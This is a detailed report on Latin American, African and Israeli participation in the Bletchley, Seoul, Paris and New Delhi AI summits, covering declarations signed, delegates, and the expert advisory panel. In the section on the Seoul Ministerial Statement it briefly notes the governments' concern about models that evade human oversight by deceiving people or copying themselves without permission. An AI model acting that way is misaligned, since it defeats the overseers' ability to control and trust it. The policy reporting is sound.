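# Latin American, African and Israeli ministers at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

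## How the three summits worked and which countries signed their declarations

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea and the AI Action Summit in Paris. Ministers, company executives and researchers attended, and at each summit a group of states agreed a joint declaration. The first summit focused narrowly on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By the third, the agenda had widened to include investment, jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to the technology.

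Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Israel each signed at least two of the summit texts. Signing here means being listed among the states that endorse a text. None of the texts is a treaty, so none requires ratification. Governments changed the lists after publication, and the versions in circulation do not always match.

### Three summits, three formats

The UK government hosted the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and chose whom to invite. About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a cap of 100 people, but the host's count is safer to use. On the first day, participants held roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and who should respond to them, and the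 states present agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, leaders, AI developers and civil society representatives discussed how governments might test new models before release.

The UK government's lists of confirmed attendees and signatories do not match. On 31 October, the day before the summit opened, its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed 27 confirmed governments besides the host, including New Zealand but not Chile. A day later, its *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) listed Chile among the signatories but not New Zealand. Both lists come to 28 countries counting the UK, so the difference doesn't show in the totals. Neither document explains it. Chile may have confirmed late, and the heading above the signatories, "The countries represented were", suggests that it had a representative there.

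New Zealand joined the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) on 23 October 2024, according to a new sentence on the declaration's official page, which the UK government updated on 13 February 2025. The wording agreed at the summit is the same as in a copy dated 1 November 2023, and no other country has joined or left.

Mexico was most likely invited to Bletchley but did not take up the invitation, since it is absent from both the attendance list and the signatories. In July 2025, a notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page described a panel of experts drawn from the 30 nations "invited" to Bletchley, and Mexico has a member on that panel. The 28 original signatories, New Zealand and Mexico add up to 30. Mexico may instead have joined the panel later, without anyone updating the description.

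South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The plan at Bletchley had been for a "mini virtual summit" within six months, but it became a two-part meeting with a different group of states in each part. Leaders met by video on the first day, when Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). No Latin American or African country was among them, and neither was Israel. Ministers met in person on the second day and produced the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. China took part in that day's discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

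France hosted the third, much larger summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS put attendance at more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. It also described a change of purpose from safety to "action", which in practice meant the adoption of AI. Attendance was therefore far less selective than at Bletchley, and signing the declaration did not distinguish a country in the same way.

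### What a signatory agreed to

The Bletchley Declaration recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. It named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern, and misuse and loss of control as the two routes to harm. Its signatories agreed that many of the risks are international and so "best addressed through international cooperation". They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They also agreed that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, especially through testing.

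The declaration also has a development clause, in which signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI to support growth. The clause is general and includes no funding or programme.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is longer and much more technical. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose "severe risks". A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such a risk becomes severe unless someone mitigates it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

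One paragraph of the statement covers AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ministers planned to share "best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" through these institutes or "other relevant institutions", so countries without an institute could also take part. They added that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. This matters to countries like Nigeria and Rwanda, where a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in local languages. The section on inclusivity goes further than the Bletchley declaration. In it, ministers committed to AI education and capacity-building, to bridging digital divides "between and within countries", and to joint research with developing countries.

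Some of the safety clauses had little immediate application to the smaller signatories. The ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but in 2024 the leading developers were concentrated in a few countries, chiefly the US and China. For Kenya or Chile, the practical parts were cooperation, training and a say in where to set the thresholds.

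The Paris summit gave more weight to development and sustainability than the earlier summits had. The first priority in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides", and the signatories stressed the urgency of helping developing countries with "artificial intelligence capacity-building". Another priority is "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet". The statement includes plans for an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. The signatories also welcomed a new public-interest AI platform, later known as Current AI, whose nine founding governments included Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

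The Paris declaration devotes one short paragraph to safety. The signatories commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The text does not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or thresholds. It does use the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice, so CSIS slightly overstated the case when it concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. But the text does not reflect the proposals on severe risks that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

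China signed the Paris declaration, but the US and the UK did not. CSIS reported that the US objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security.

None of these texts creates obligations that a court or another government could enforce. A signatory need not pass a law, set up a safety institute, test a model, pay into a fund or report on its progress. The verbs are "resolve", "encourage", "recognise" and "plan to", often qualified by "as appropriate". Six days before the Paris summit opened, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the Paris text to member states as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Paris Statement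 also covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits did, according to its first footnote.

Signing the Bletchley declaration did not commit a state to everything agreed at the summit. The plan to test models before release was agreed separately on the second day, and the UK government attributed it to "a number of countries" and the companies. At Seoul, 16 technology companies promised in their own document to publish safety frameworks.

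### The advisory panel and the New Delhi summit

Bletchley's most lasting result for these seven countries may be a scientific report. States there supported an independent review of the evidence on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Members of an Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments, advise him on the content and are also expected to promote the findings at home.

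The panel already included the Brazilian, Chilean and Israeli nominees for the interim edition of May 2024, presented shortly before the Seoul summit (Bengio, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). By the first full edition, it covered 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). All seven countries still had a place in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) does not list the United States among the panel's countries, though it had a nominee the previous July.

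A seat on the panel carries limited weight. Members gave "technical feedback only", and neither they nor their governments endorse a policy by taking part. But the seat gives a country a continuing part in the scientific work, and the country keeps it even if it doesn't sign a summit declaration. Brazil kept its member after not signing the Seoul text, as Israel did after not signing the Paris one.

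Brazil and Chile nominated university academics. Kenya and Nigeria nominated officials or advisers from their digital ministries, and Israel nominated the head of its national plan for AI infrastructure. Rwanda's nominee, Crystal Rugege, runs the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and Mexico's, José Ramón López Portillo, is the managing director of the company LobsterTel.

India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian foreign ministry's list of endorsers for the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. This list grew too. An earlier copy of the declaration, on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, has 87 countries, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The declaration is mainly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. In it, the endorsers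 call their guidelines and principles "voluntary and non-binding".

### Who signed what

The table shows which declarations each of the seven countries signed and whether it was represented on the panel. It also covers eight other Latin American and African countries that signed in Paris. The leaders' Seoul Declaration has no column because none of these countries signed it.

| State | Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris Statement, Feb 2025 | Nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, July 2025 | New Delhi declaration, Feb 2026 |
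|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | yes | no | yes | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | yes |
| Chile | yes | yes | yes | Raquel Pezoa | yes |
| Mexico | no | yes | yes | José Ramón López Portillo | yes |
| Kenya | yes | yes | yes | Mary Kerema | yes |
| Nigeria | yes | yes | yes | Olubunmi Ajala | no |
| Rwanda | yes | yes | yes | Crystal Rugege | yes |
| Israel | yes | yes | no | Ziv Katzir | yes |
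| Colombia | no | no | later list only | none | yes |
| Uruguay | no | no | yes | none | no |
| Côte d'Ivoire | no | no | later list only | none | no |
| Djibouti | no | no | yes | none | no |
| Egypt | no | no | later list only | none | yes |
| Morocco | no | no | yes | none | yes |
| Senegal | no | no | yes | none | yes |
| South Africa | no | no | earlier lists only | none | no |

Of the seven countries, only Chile, Kenya and Rwanda signed the declarations of all four summits. Nigeria signed the first three but not New Delhi's.

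Brazil's missing signature at Seoul and Israel's in Paris attract the most attention, but they look less odd when compared with the full lists of signatories. Between Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' session, Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out, although the EU's signature covered Ireland, and Mexico and New Zealand joined. Between the Seoul ministers' session and the first Paris list, six countries dropped out: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. All of them except Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Israel was therefore missing from the Paris list alongside its closest ally, the US, but this doesn't prove that they had the same motive. The Philippines and Saudi Arabia were also missing, and their reasons may have been unrelated to those of the US.

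### The changing Paris list

At least three versions of the Paris list exist. The French presidency, the Élysée, issued the first on 11 February 2025, the summit's closing day. It has 58 numbered country entries, but Estonia appears twice, at 15 and 16, so the true number is 57. It also includes 15 other signatories, among them the UN, the African Union Commission, the AI company Hugging Face and ALAI, a Latin American internet association.

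The second version looks like a correction. The French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries. It omits the companies and associations, leaving only the EU and the African Union Commission alongside the countries. The Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement has the same names. The French text is still dated 11 February, so readers cannot identify the version by its date alone.

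A later list has 61 countries. Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt are among the additions, while South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican, which were on both earlier versions, are no longer on it. Israel is on none of the three lists.

The additions are easy to explain, because BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration*, a report from an Indian news outlet, gave the count as 58 and noted that more countries might join later. No public explanation of the removals has surfaced. A government may have withdrawn, or the organisers may have listed it without a final confirmation. The first list names Estonia twice, which suggests it was compiled in a hurry and makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but that is a guess. The change matters considerably for South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025 and, according to the later list,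 has signed none of the texts in the table.

The press totals do not show which version is final. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", so its total cannot refer to a list of 61 countries.

### Were lower-income countries thinly represented?

Critics complain that Bletchley included few of the world's poorer countries in a meeting on a technology with worldwide effects, and the list of signatories supports them. Three of the 28 signatories were African, from a continent of 54 states, and two were Latin American. Only Rwanda was in the World Bank's low-income group at the time. The academic and civil society guests were even less representative. Of the 46 such bodies on the UK government list, one is a pan-African institution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and one is a Latin American university, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Most of the rest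 are British or North American.

According to the UK government summary, participants at the summit made a similar point about developing countries that have limited access to the technology needed to build AI "but will still be significantly impacted by its deployment and use".

Before the Bletchley summit, governments did much of their work together on AI through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that fund joint projects on responsible AI. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and China belonged to none of the three, and Brazil belonged only to the Global Partnership. Bletchley was the three African governments' first small meeting on the most advanced AI systems, and many participants there agreed that frontier risks required them to "look beyond traditional groupings".

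Both claims hold, because Bletchley had many countries for a club but few for a world conference. The criticism applies more strongly to the leaders' session in Seoul, where all ten countries were high-income economies and the parties set out their ambition for an international network on the science of AI safety. CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the series, but its figure for Seoul was that session's 11 signatories. The comparison is unfair because it leaves out the ministers' session a day later, which had 27 countries, three of them African and two Latin American, as at Bletchley.

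Representation widened after that. The first Paris list has seven African and four Latin American states, and the New Delhi list has 12 African states and 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Over the same period the safety content shrank, from a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley to a remark in New Delhi that understanding "potential security aspects remains important". The wider membership may be part of the reason, since CSIS observed that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder, but it is unlikely to be the only one. The US and the UK, two of the governments with the most influence over frontier AI, signed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one, and the French hosts had chosen to talk about investment and adoption before any of the new signatories arrived.

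## Latin American delegations: Brazil, Chile, Mexico and others

A week before the Bletchley summit, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago to agree on what they wanted from international talks on AI. Twenty states signed the resulting Santiago Declaration. Only two of them, Brazil and Chile, later signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The region's best-documented delegates are Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, and Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, who both went to the Paris summit in February 2025. Earlier delegations are much less well documented. The UK government's attendance list for Bletchley and the summit's declaration both list governments rather than people, so they don't show who represented Brazil or Chile.

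### The Santiago Declaration

Chile's science ministry (MinCiencia) convened the Santiago meeting on 23 and 24 October 2023 with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, a regional development bank. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists 20 signatories, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026* reports that 24 countries attended, so a few probably did not sign.

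Etcheverry said the main aim was to create a forum that would give the region "a common voice" on AI, Mediabanco reported. The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) criticizes the absence or poor representation of developing countries in global technology governance. It calls for coordinated positions and for Latin Americans to do more in AI than supply raw data and manual annotation (the labelling of training data), which it describes as work of low added value.

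Most of the risks in the declaration are to rights and livelihoods: discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment and damage to democracy. It does not mention frontier AI or the catastrophic harms that governments discussed at Bletchley a week later. It calls for the "safe" design and use of AI, and for an analysis of whether countries need new laws, including rules that apply before a system reaches the public.

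The main practical result was a working group, chaired by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The declaration set up only the working group, and MinCiencia still called it a working group in its handover report at the end of the 2022–2026 government. A profile of Etcheverry by le Priol (2024), a journalist for the French newspaper La Croix, was therefore premature in describing the council as already in existence.

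Colombia hosted a related meeting in Cartagena in August 2024. The second summit of the Santiago process, hosted by Uruguay that October, produced the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024). According to MinCiencia, the governments in Montevideo made the working group permanent, approved a roadmap for 2024–2025 and decided to hold a ministerial summit every year. The third summit was due in the Dominican Republic in October 2025, but the organisers postponed it to early 2026, hoping to attract more senior politicians.

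Latin American governments showed little unity in what they signed at the global summits. Brazil signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, Mexico signed in Seoul but not at Bletchley, and Argentina signed none of the three main texts open to it. The Santiago process gave these governments shared language on ethics and development, but it did not lead them to act as a bloc.

### Brazil and the missing Seoul signature

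Brazil was probably invited to the ministers' session in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) describes a session with 30 countries taking part in the international scientific report on AI safety. Brazil already had a member on that report's Expert Advisory Panel.

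The programme's total of 30 matches the 27 countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement plus the three Bletchley signatories that did not, so Brazil was very likely among the 30. It may have attended without signing, as China did. But the programme shows only whom the hosts expected, so it cannot confirm that Brazil came.

The ministers' text from the AI Seoul Summit lists the countries that agreed to it but includes no reasons for absences, and it is unclear why Brazil is missing. Brazil probably did not reject the whole process, since it kept its seat on the panel and signed the next summit's declaration nine months later. It may have objected to the detailed clauses on severe risks, preferred to discuss them at the UN, or sent nobody with the authority to sign.

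### Vieira's argument in Paris

In Paris, Vieira led a delegation that included many senior officials, according to *Por uma IA inclusiva e sustentável para as pessoas e o planeta* (Aith, 2025). On 10 February he spoke on a panel about effective, efficient and inclusive governance. According to a foreign ministry note republished by O Mundo Diplomático, he warned that the AI revolution could have serious consequences for democratic systems if governments left it "without controls in the hands of a few actors". He also called for an inclusive process of international governance, with proper representation for developing countries and a role for institutions such as the UN.

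Vieira was worried about the people who would keep control of AI, a different danger from the misuse and loss of control at the centre of the Bletchley Declaration. Better testing would not address his concern, because a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still give a handful of companies or states too much power.

Wider representation might not answer it either. Including more governments would make the rules more legitimate, but governments would still need a way to restrain the companies that build the models. The ministry's note does not specify which controls Vieira had in mind, and the Paris Statement, which Brazil signed, contains no enforceable ones. Aith, a professor of public health at the University of São Paulo, nevertheless welcomed the statement as support for regulation and argued that weak rules for social media had already allowed hate speech and falsehoods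 to spread, a mistake governments should not repeat with AI.

### From Paris to BRICS and New Delhi

Brazil took up the same theme five months later, when it hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and South Africa. The group's leaders adopted a declaration on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to D'Auria's article *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* on the Brazilian BRICS website.

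Lula's warning is similar to Vieira's, but the BRICS declaration emphasises national sovereignty more. According to D'Auria's summary, the leaders affirmed that each country may write its own AI rules, protect its data and build its technological autonomy. A government can consistently want both a say in global rules and freedom at home, but the two would conflict if the global rules became binding, for example by requiring tests that a member state did not want to impose on its companies.

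It is also hard to present BRICS as representing countries left out of AI, because China is a member and is one of the few countries with leading AI developers. China's interests in a debate about concentrated power differ from Brazil's.

Brazil endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. Two months earlier, Zanatta (2025), a co-director of the civil society organisation Data Privacy Brasil, had argued in *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* that the summit could help shift the debate towards social priorities and countries with less state capacity. Zanatta noted that it would be the first in the series held in the Global South. India planned to focus on development, work, inclusion and public services, whereas the British hosts had focused on existential risk. Zanatta also saw a link with Brazil's position on the BRICS declaration. Zanatta's hopes are evidence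 of how Brazilian civil society saw the summit, not of what Brazil's delegates said there.

### The proposed Brazilian institute

The proposal for a Brazilian AI safety institute came from ITS Rio, a technology policy institute outside the government. The foreign affairs think tank CEBRI supported the work, and Microsoft provided some of the funding. The report, published after the Paris summit, proposes an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" (AISO). The name reflects ITS Rio's view that the first AI safety institutes had concentrated too much on risk, and that a second wave should also help countries benefit from AI.

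The AISO would advise government and industry but would not regulate. Technical experts would lead it, adapting existing test methods for Brazil and working with safety institutes abroad. Governments run all the existing institutes, but neither the government nor the private sector alone would control the AISO.

Independence might protect the institute from being controlled by a minister or a company, but it would also leave it reliant on developers' goodwill, because an advisory body without legal powers cannot make them hand over models for testing. Microsoft's funding also deserves some attention, since the institute might one day have to assess the company's products.

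Another possible objection is that the AISO would duplicate existing work. Critics of the first institutes said they repeated the work of standards bodies, and Brazil already has one, Inmetro, which had recently opened its own AI centre. The country's data protection authority also deals with AI that involves personal data. ITS Rio answered that the AISO would support these organisations and do only what they could not.

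ITS Rio called its report exploratory and a starting point for debate. The report is not an official plan, and it is unclear whether the Brazilian government had taken up the idea by 2026.

### Chile and Aisén Etcheverry

Chile took part in the British, Korean and French summits, according to the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores de Chile's *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a submission to the UN on military AI. Chile therefore almost certainly had a representative at Bletchley, although it was missing from the attendance list from the day before the summit. The ministry did not name its delegates. The Seoul text's opening words, "We, the Ministers of", do not prove that a Chilean minister travelled to Seoul, or that the minister was Etcheverry.

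Etcheverry's part in the regional talks is much clearer. Etcheverry, a former lawyer who had worked for Oracle and Amazon, became science minister in 2023 and convened the Santiago meeting. Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, publicly credited Chile's leadership there, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023).

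The minister's main concern was that AI should take account of different cultures. Etcheverry told le Priol that many speakers of Chile's indigenous languages have neither a phone nor a computer, so their data is missing from the internet. Models trained on web data will therefore represent them badly. Etcheverry wanted to include these communities in the development of AI, whether or not they used it.

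In Paris, Etcheverry's most visible work was with France. On 10 February 2025, Chile's embassy held a launch for a Franco-Chilean AI centre, which the two governments had agreed to create the previous November. Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of the French research institute Inria, runs the centre. Etcheverry also said that Chile was on the summit's organising committee, according to Inria Chile's press release *Cumbre de Acción sobre la Inteligencia Artificial de París* (2025). At an official side event, Etcheverry called the centre a tool for "Chilean, French, but also Latin American and European" scientists (Inria Chile, *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI*, 2025).

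One of the centre's five priorities for 2025 was a joint project with INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and safety. Researchers would develop methods, benchmarks and tools to measure the reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency of AI systems. This is the most concrete safety work connected with a Latin American delegation in Paris, but the press release describes only a plan and gives no budget or results. The other priorities were generative AI for languages with little data, shared computing, research internships and a Franco-Chilean summit.

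In the UN submission, Chile's foreign ministry also addressed more extreme risks. It called for efforts to stop AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. The first concern overlaps with the Seoul clauses on chemical and biological weapons. The ministry added that controls on military AI should not undermine fair access to civilian AI.

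### Why Chile joined Current AI

Chile was a founding member of Current AI, the public-interest foundation launched in Paris, as *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* reported. The Chilean government does not seem to have explained why it joined, but its other projects suggest two motives.

The first is the partnership with France. When the two countries agreed to create their AI centre, Etcheverry linked it to the coming Paris summit and said it would strengthen Chile's position in responsible AI, according to Mediabanco. It was then natural for Chile to join an initiative that France was promoting at the summit.

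Chile also wanted to depend less on foreign models. MinCiencia listed "technological sovereignty" among the aims of its AI policy, citing an OECD figure that the US, China and Europe develop more than 90% of advanced models. The ministry supported Latam-GPT, an open-source language model built with data from the region, which the Chilean research centre Cenia had proposed in 2023. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Chile launched the model on 10 February 2026. The project began before Current AI existed, and the April 2025 agreement that formalised it was between the ministry, Cenia and CAF. Latam-GPT helps explain Chile's interest in Current AI, but it is not evidence of what Chile gained from membership.

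Juan Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Chile, called Etcheverry the right person to lead a regional discussion but told le Priol that there was a "tension" between Chile's coordinating role and its own technological ambitions. A shared model like Latam-GPT may ease that tension if other countries have a real say in its development.

### Mexico, Uruguay, Colombia and the absent states

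Mexico signed the texts in Santiago, Seoul and Paris, but its delegates at the two global summits remain unidentified. Mexico may have been invited to Bletchley and not taken up the invitation, since CSIS reports that Seoul used the Bletchley invitation list. This evidence is weak, because the same article says that the Seoul leaders' session brought together the same governments as Bletchley, although only ten countries agreed to the session's declaration. MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) does not include Mexico among the 17 governments present at the Cartagena meeting.

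The heads of the Uruguayan and Colombian delegations in Paris are also unidentified. Both countries had hosted regional AI meetings in roughly the previous six months. At least one Colombian representative attended the embassy launch of the Franco-Chilean centre in Paris during the summit.

Argentina and Peru are the most populous Latin American countries missing from the Paris lists, followed by Venezuela. Argentina and Peru had representatives at the embassy launch. According to Inria Chile, Peru's was César Vílchez Inga, the country's secretary for government and digital transformation. Their presence does not prove that either country had a seat at the summit itself. But both had signed the Santiago Declaration and attended the Cartagena meeting six months before Paris, so their missing signatures are poor evidence that they lacked interest in international work on AI.

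## African delegations: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and others

Nigeria, Rwanda and Kenya were the only African countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and all three also signed the Paris summit's statement. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital economy minister, and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for technology and innovation, both attended the Bletchley and Paris summits. Kenya's delegates are harder to trace. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

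| Country | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Bosun Tijani | unidentified | Bosun Tijani |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire | unidentified | Paula Ingabire |
| Kenya | unidentified | unidentified | unidentified |

The Seoul column is empty because the ministers' text lists governments, not people.

### Tijani at Bletchley

In a speech at Bletchley, Tijani called AI a historic chance to create "ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence for global development". He added that governments had to keep in mind its "safe ethical and inclusive development", according to *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, a report from the African technology news site Condia. Safety was therefore one of three conditions he placed on a technology he mainly welcomed. The reported passage does not mention the catastrophic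 harms described in the declaration, which Nigeria signed at the summit.

Tijani also said in a statement that policymakers had a duty to ensure that Nigeria "can participate and mainstream value creation from AI", and that working with "long-standing allies" would help. TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development* presents this as a remark he made at the summit. It was probably a prepared text, since nearly the same words appear in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) and in Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration*, which drew on a statement from the British mission in Nigeria.

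The statement doesn't mention safety, but that means little because the British press release was about a new development fund. A minister welcoming money for training and datasets had no particular reason to bring up dangerous models.

### Tijani's programme in Paris

*#WeekInReview* (2025), from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, describes Tijani's trip to Paris day by day. On 10 February he gave the BBC World Service an interview about AI and productivity, met a Gates Foundation official and discussed possible joint work with delegates from the US and India. He then joined a panel on linguistic diversity, where he argued for AI systems that recognise and support each country's languages. His last event that day was a discussion at the AI Africa Village about a unified approach to AI across the continent.

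On 11 February he attended the leaders' plenary at the Grand Palais and met James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, to ask about support for Nigeria's AI plans. He also joined a meeting between President Bola Tinubu and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Tinubu talked about diversifying the economy through industry and digital technology, and Pichai was keen to extend Google's existing work on AI skills in Nigeria. The previous October, Google had given ₦2.8 billion (about $1.7 million) for AI training. The ministry reports that Tinubu attended this meeting but does not mention him at the plenary, so it is unclear from its account whether he took part in the summit itself.

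That evening Tijani went to a dinner on online disinformation in Africa. Of the events in the ministry's account, it was the closest in subject to the Paris Statement's short paragraph on safety.

### Did safety keep its place in Tijani's argument?

In *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024), an interview with the French research group Groupe d'études géopolitiques four months before the Paris summit, Tijani explained why he put productivity first. He argued that people in richer countries can concentrate on safety and ethics because their companies already benefit from AI. Most countries in the Global South have not seen those benefits, so a debate that starts with risks does not seem to be about them. Their governments would find it easier to discuss rules, he argued, if the debate started with what AI can do for farms, schools and hospitals.

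Tijani said that "nations do not have any other choice but to regulate." He argued that African governments could not simply adapt the EU's AI Act, because doing so would miss local conditions. He also worried about older people sharing content without recognising that it was AI-generated.

His argument makes political sense, because a minister with a small budget will struggle to justify testing foreign models before AI has done anything for voters. It is weaker for the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, because they cross borders. A country without an AI industry can still suffer a biological attack or AI-assisted fraud, and if it waits for the economic benefits first, other governments may have settled the rules by then. Tijani himself insisted that Nigeria could not "outsource the leadership" on AI to a northern country, which is a good reason to join the safety debate early.

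The Paris programme followed the priorities in the interview. The ministry described the summit as an effort to set up guardrails, but it recorded no remarks by Tijani on the severe risks in the Seoul text. Its list of meetings may have left some out, but he seems to have emphasised safety less in his public case for AI in Paris than at Bletchley, where the emphasis was already modest. The summit's own agenda had also shifted away from safety.

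Governance later became more prominent, mainly as an economic argument. Tijani told a London meeting on a planned National AI Trust that "the competitiveness of any society starts with governance", according to his ministry's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. The trust would guide AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation. Tijani also called for participation in AI "beyond the US and the West".

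### Paula Ingabire and the Kigali summit

A photo caption in Condia places Ingabire at Bletchley with Tijani. Ingabire's statement from the summit comes from the UK government press release on development funding, so it may not have been part of a speech. Ingabire blamed Africa's slow start in earlier technological revolutions on a lack of local production, and said the new partnership would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers, in the AI revolution". Rwanda, Ingabire said, wanted to be where Africans tried out new products for the continent.

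The Santiago Declaration makes a similar complaint about Latin America's role. Rwanda had already started to address the problem at home by adopting a national AI policy in April 2023, with a budget of about $76.5 million over five years. Several months before Bletchley, Ingabire said of the policy that Rwanda aimed to become Africa's leading destination for developing "trustworthy AI technologies", so Rwanda saw trustworthiness partly as a way to attract developers.

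In Paris, Ingabire was on the AI Africa Village panel with Tijani, according to Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. The other speakers were Wamkele Mene, head of the secretariat of the African Continental Free Trade Area, and Honorato Evita Oma, a minister from Equatorial Guinea. They compared their countries' projects and supported a common African approach. In its account, the ministry does not attribute any specific remark to Ingabire.

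Rwanda's most visible role was hosting the Kigali summit two months later, in April 2025. Signatories of the AI Action Summit statement in Paris had named the Kigali summit as one of several events at which they would "follow up on our commitments". Those commitments were not binding, so there was little to follow up on in a strict sense, but the reference gave an African government a recognised place in the calendar of AI summits a year before the series reached the Global South.

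### Who represented Kenya?

The UK government press release that quotes Tijani and Ingabire also quotes Eliud Owalo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy at the time of Bletchley. Owalo hoped the partnership would widen preparedness for risks and ensure that "developing countries are not left behind in the AI revolution". The press release does not show that Owalo attended the summit.

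Philip Thigo is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, the first post of its kind in Africa according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo*. He has represented Kenya in other international talks on AI safety, but this does not prove he attended any of the three summits. His best-documented remarks come from a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco, held between the Seoul and Paris summits.

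Two months before Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, its government stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, from recruiting new users while officials investigated privacy and security, Condia reported. The declaration mentions privacy but mainly deals with more advanced systems, which were a less immediate concern for Kenya.

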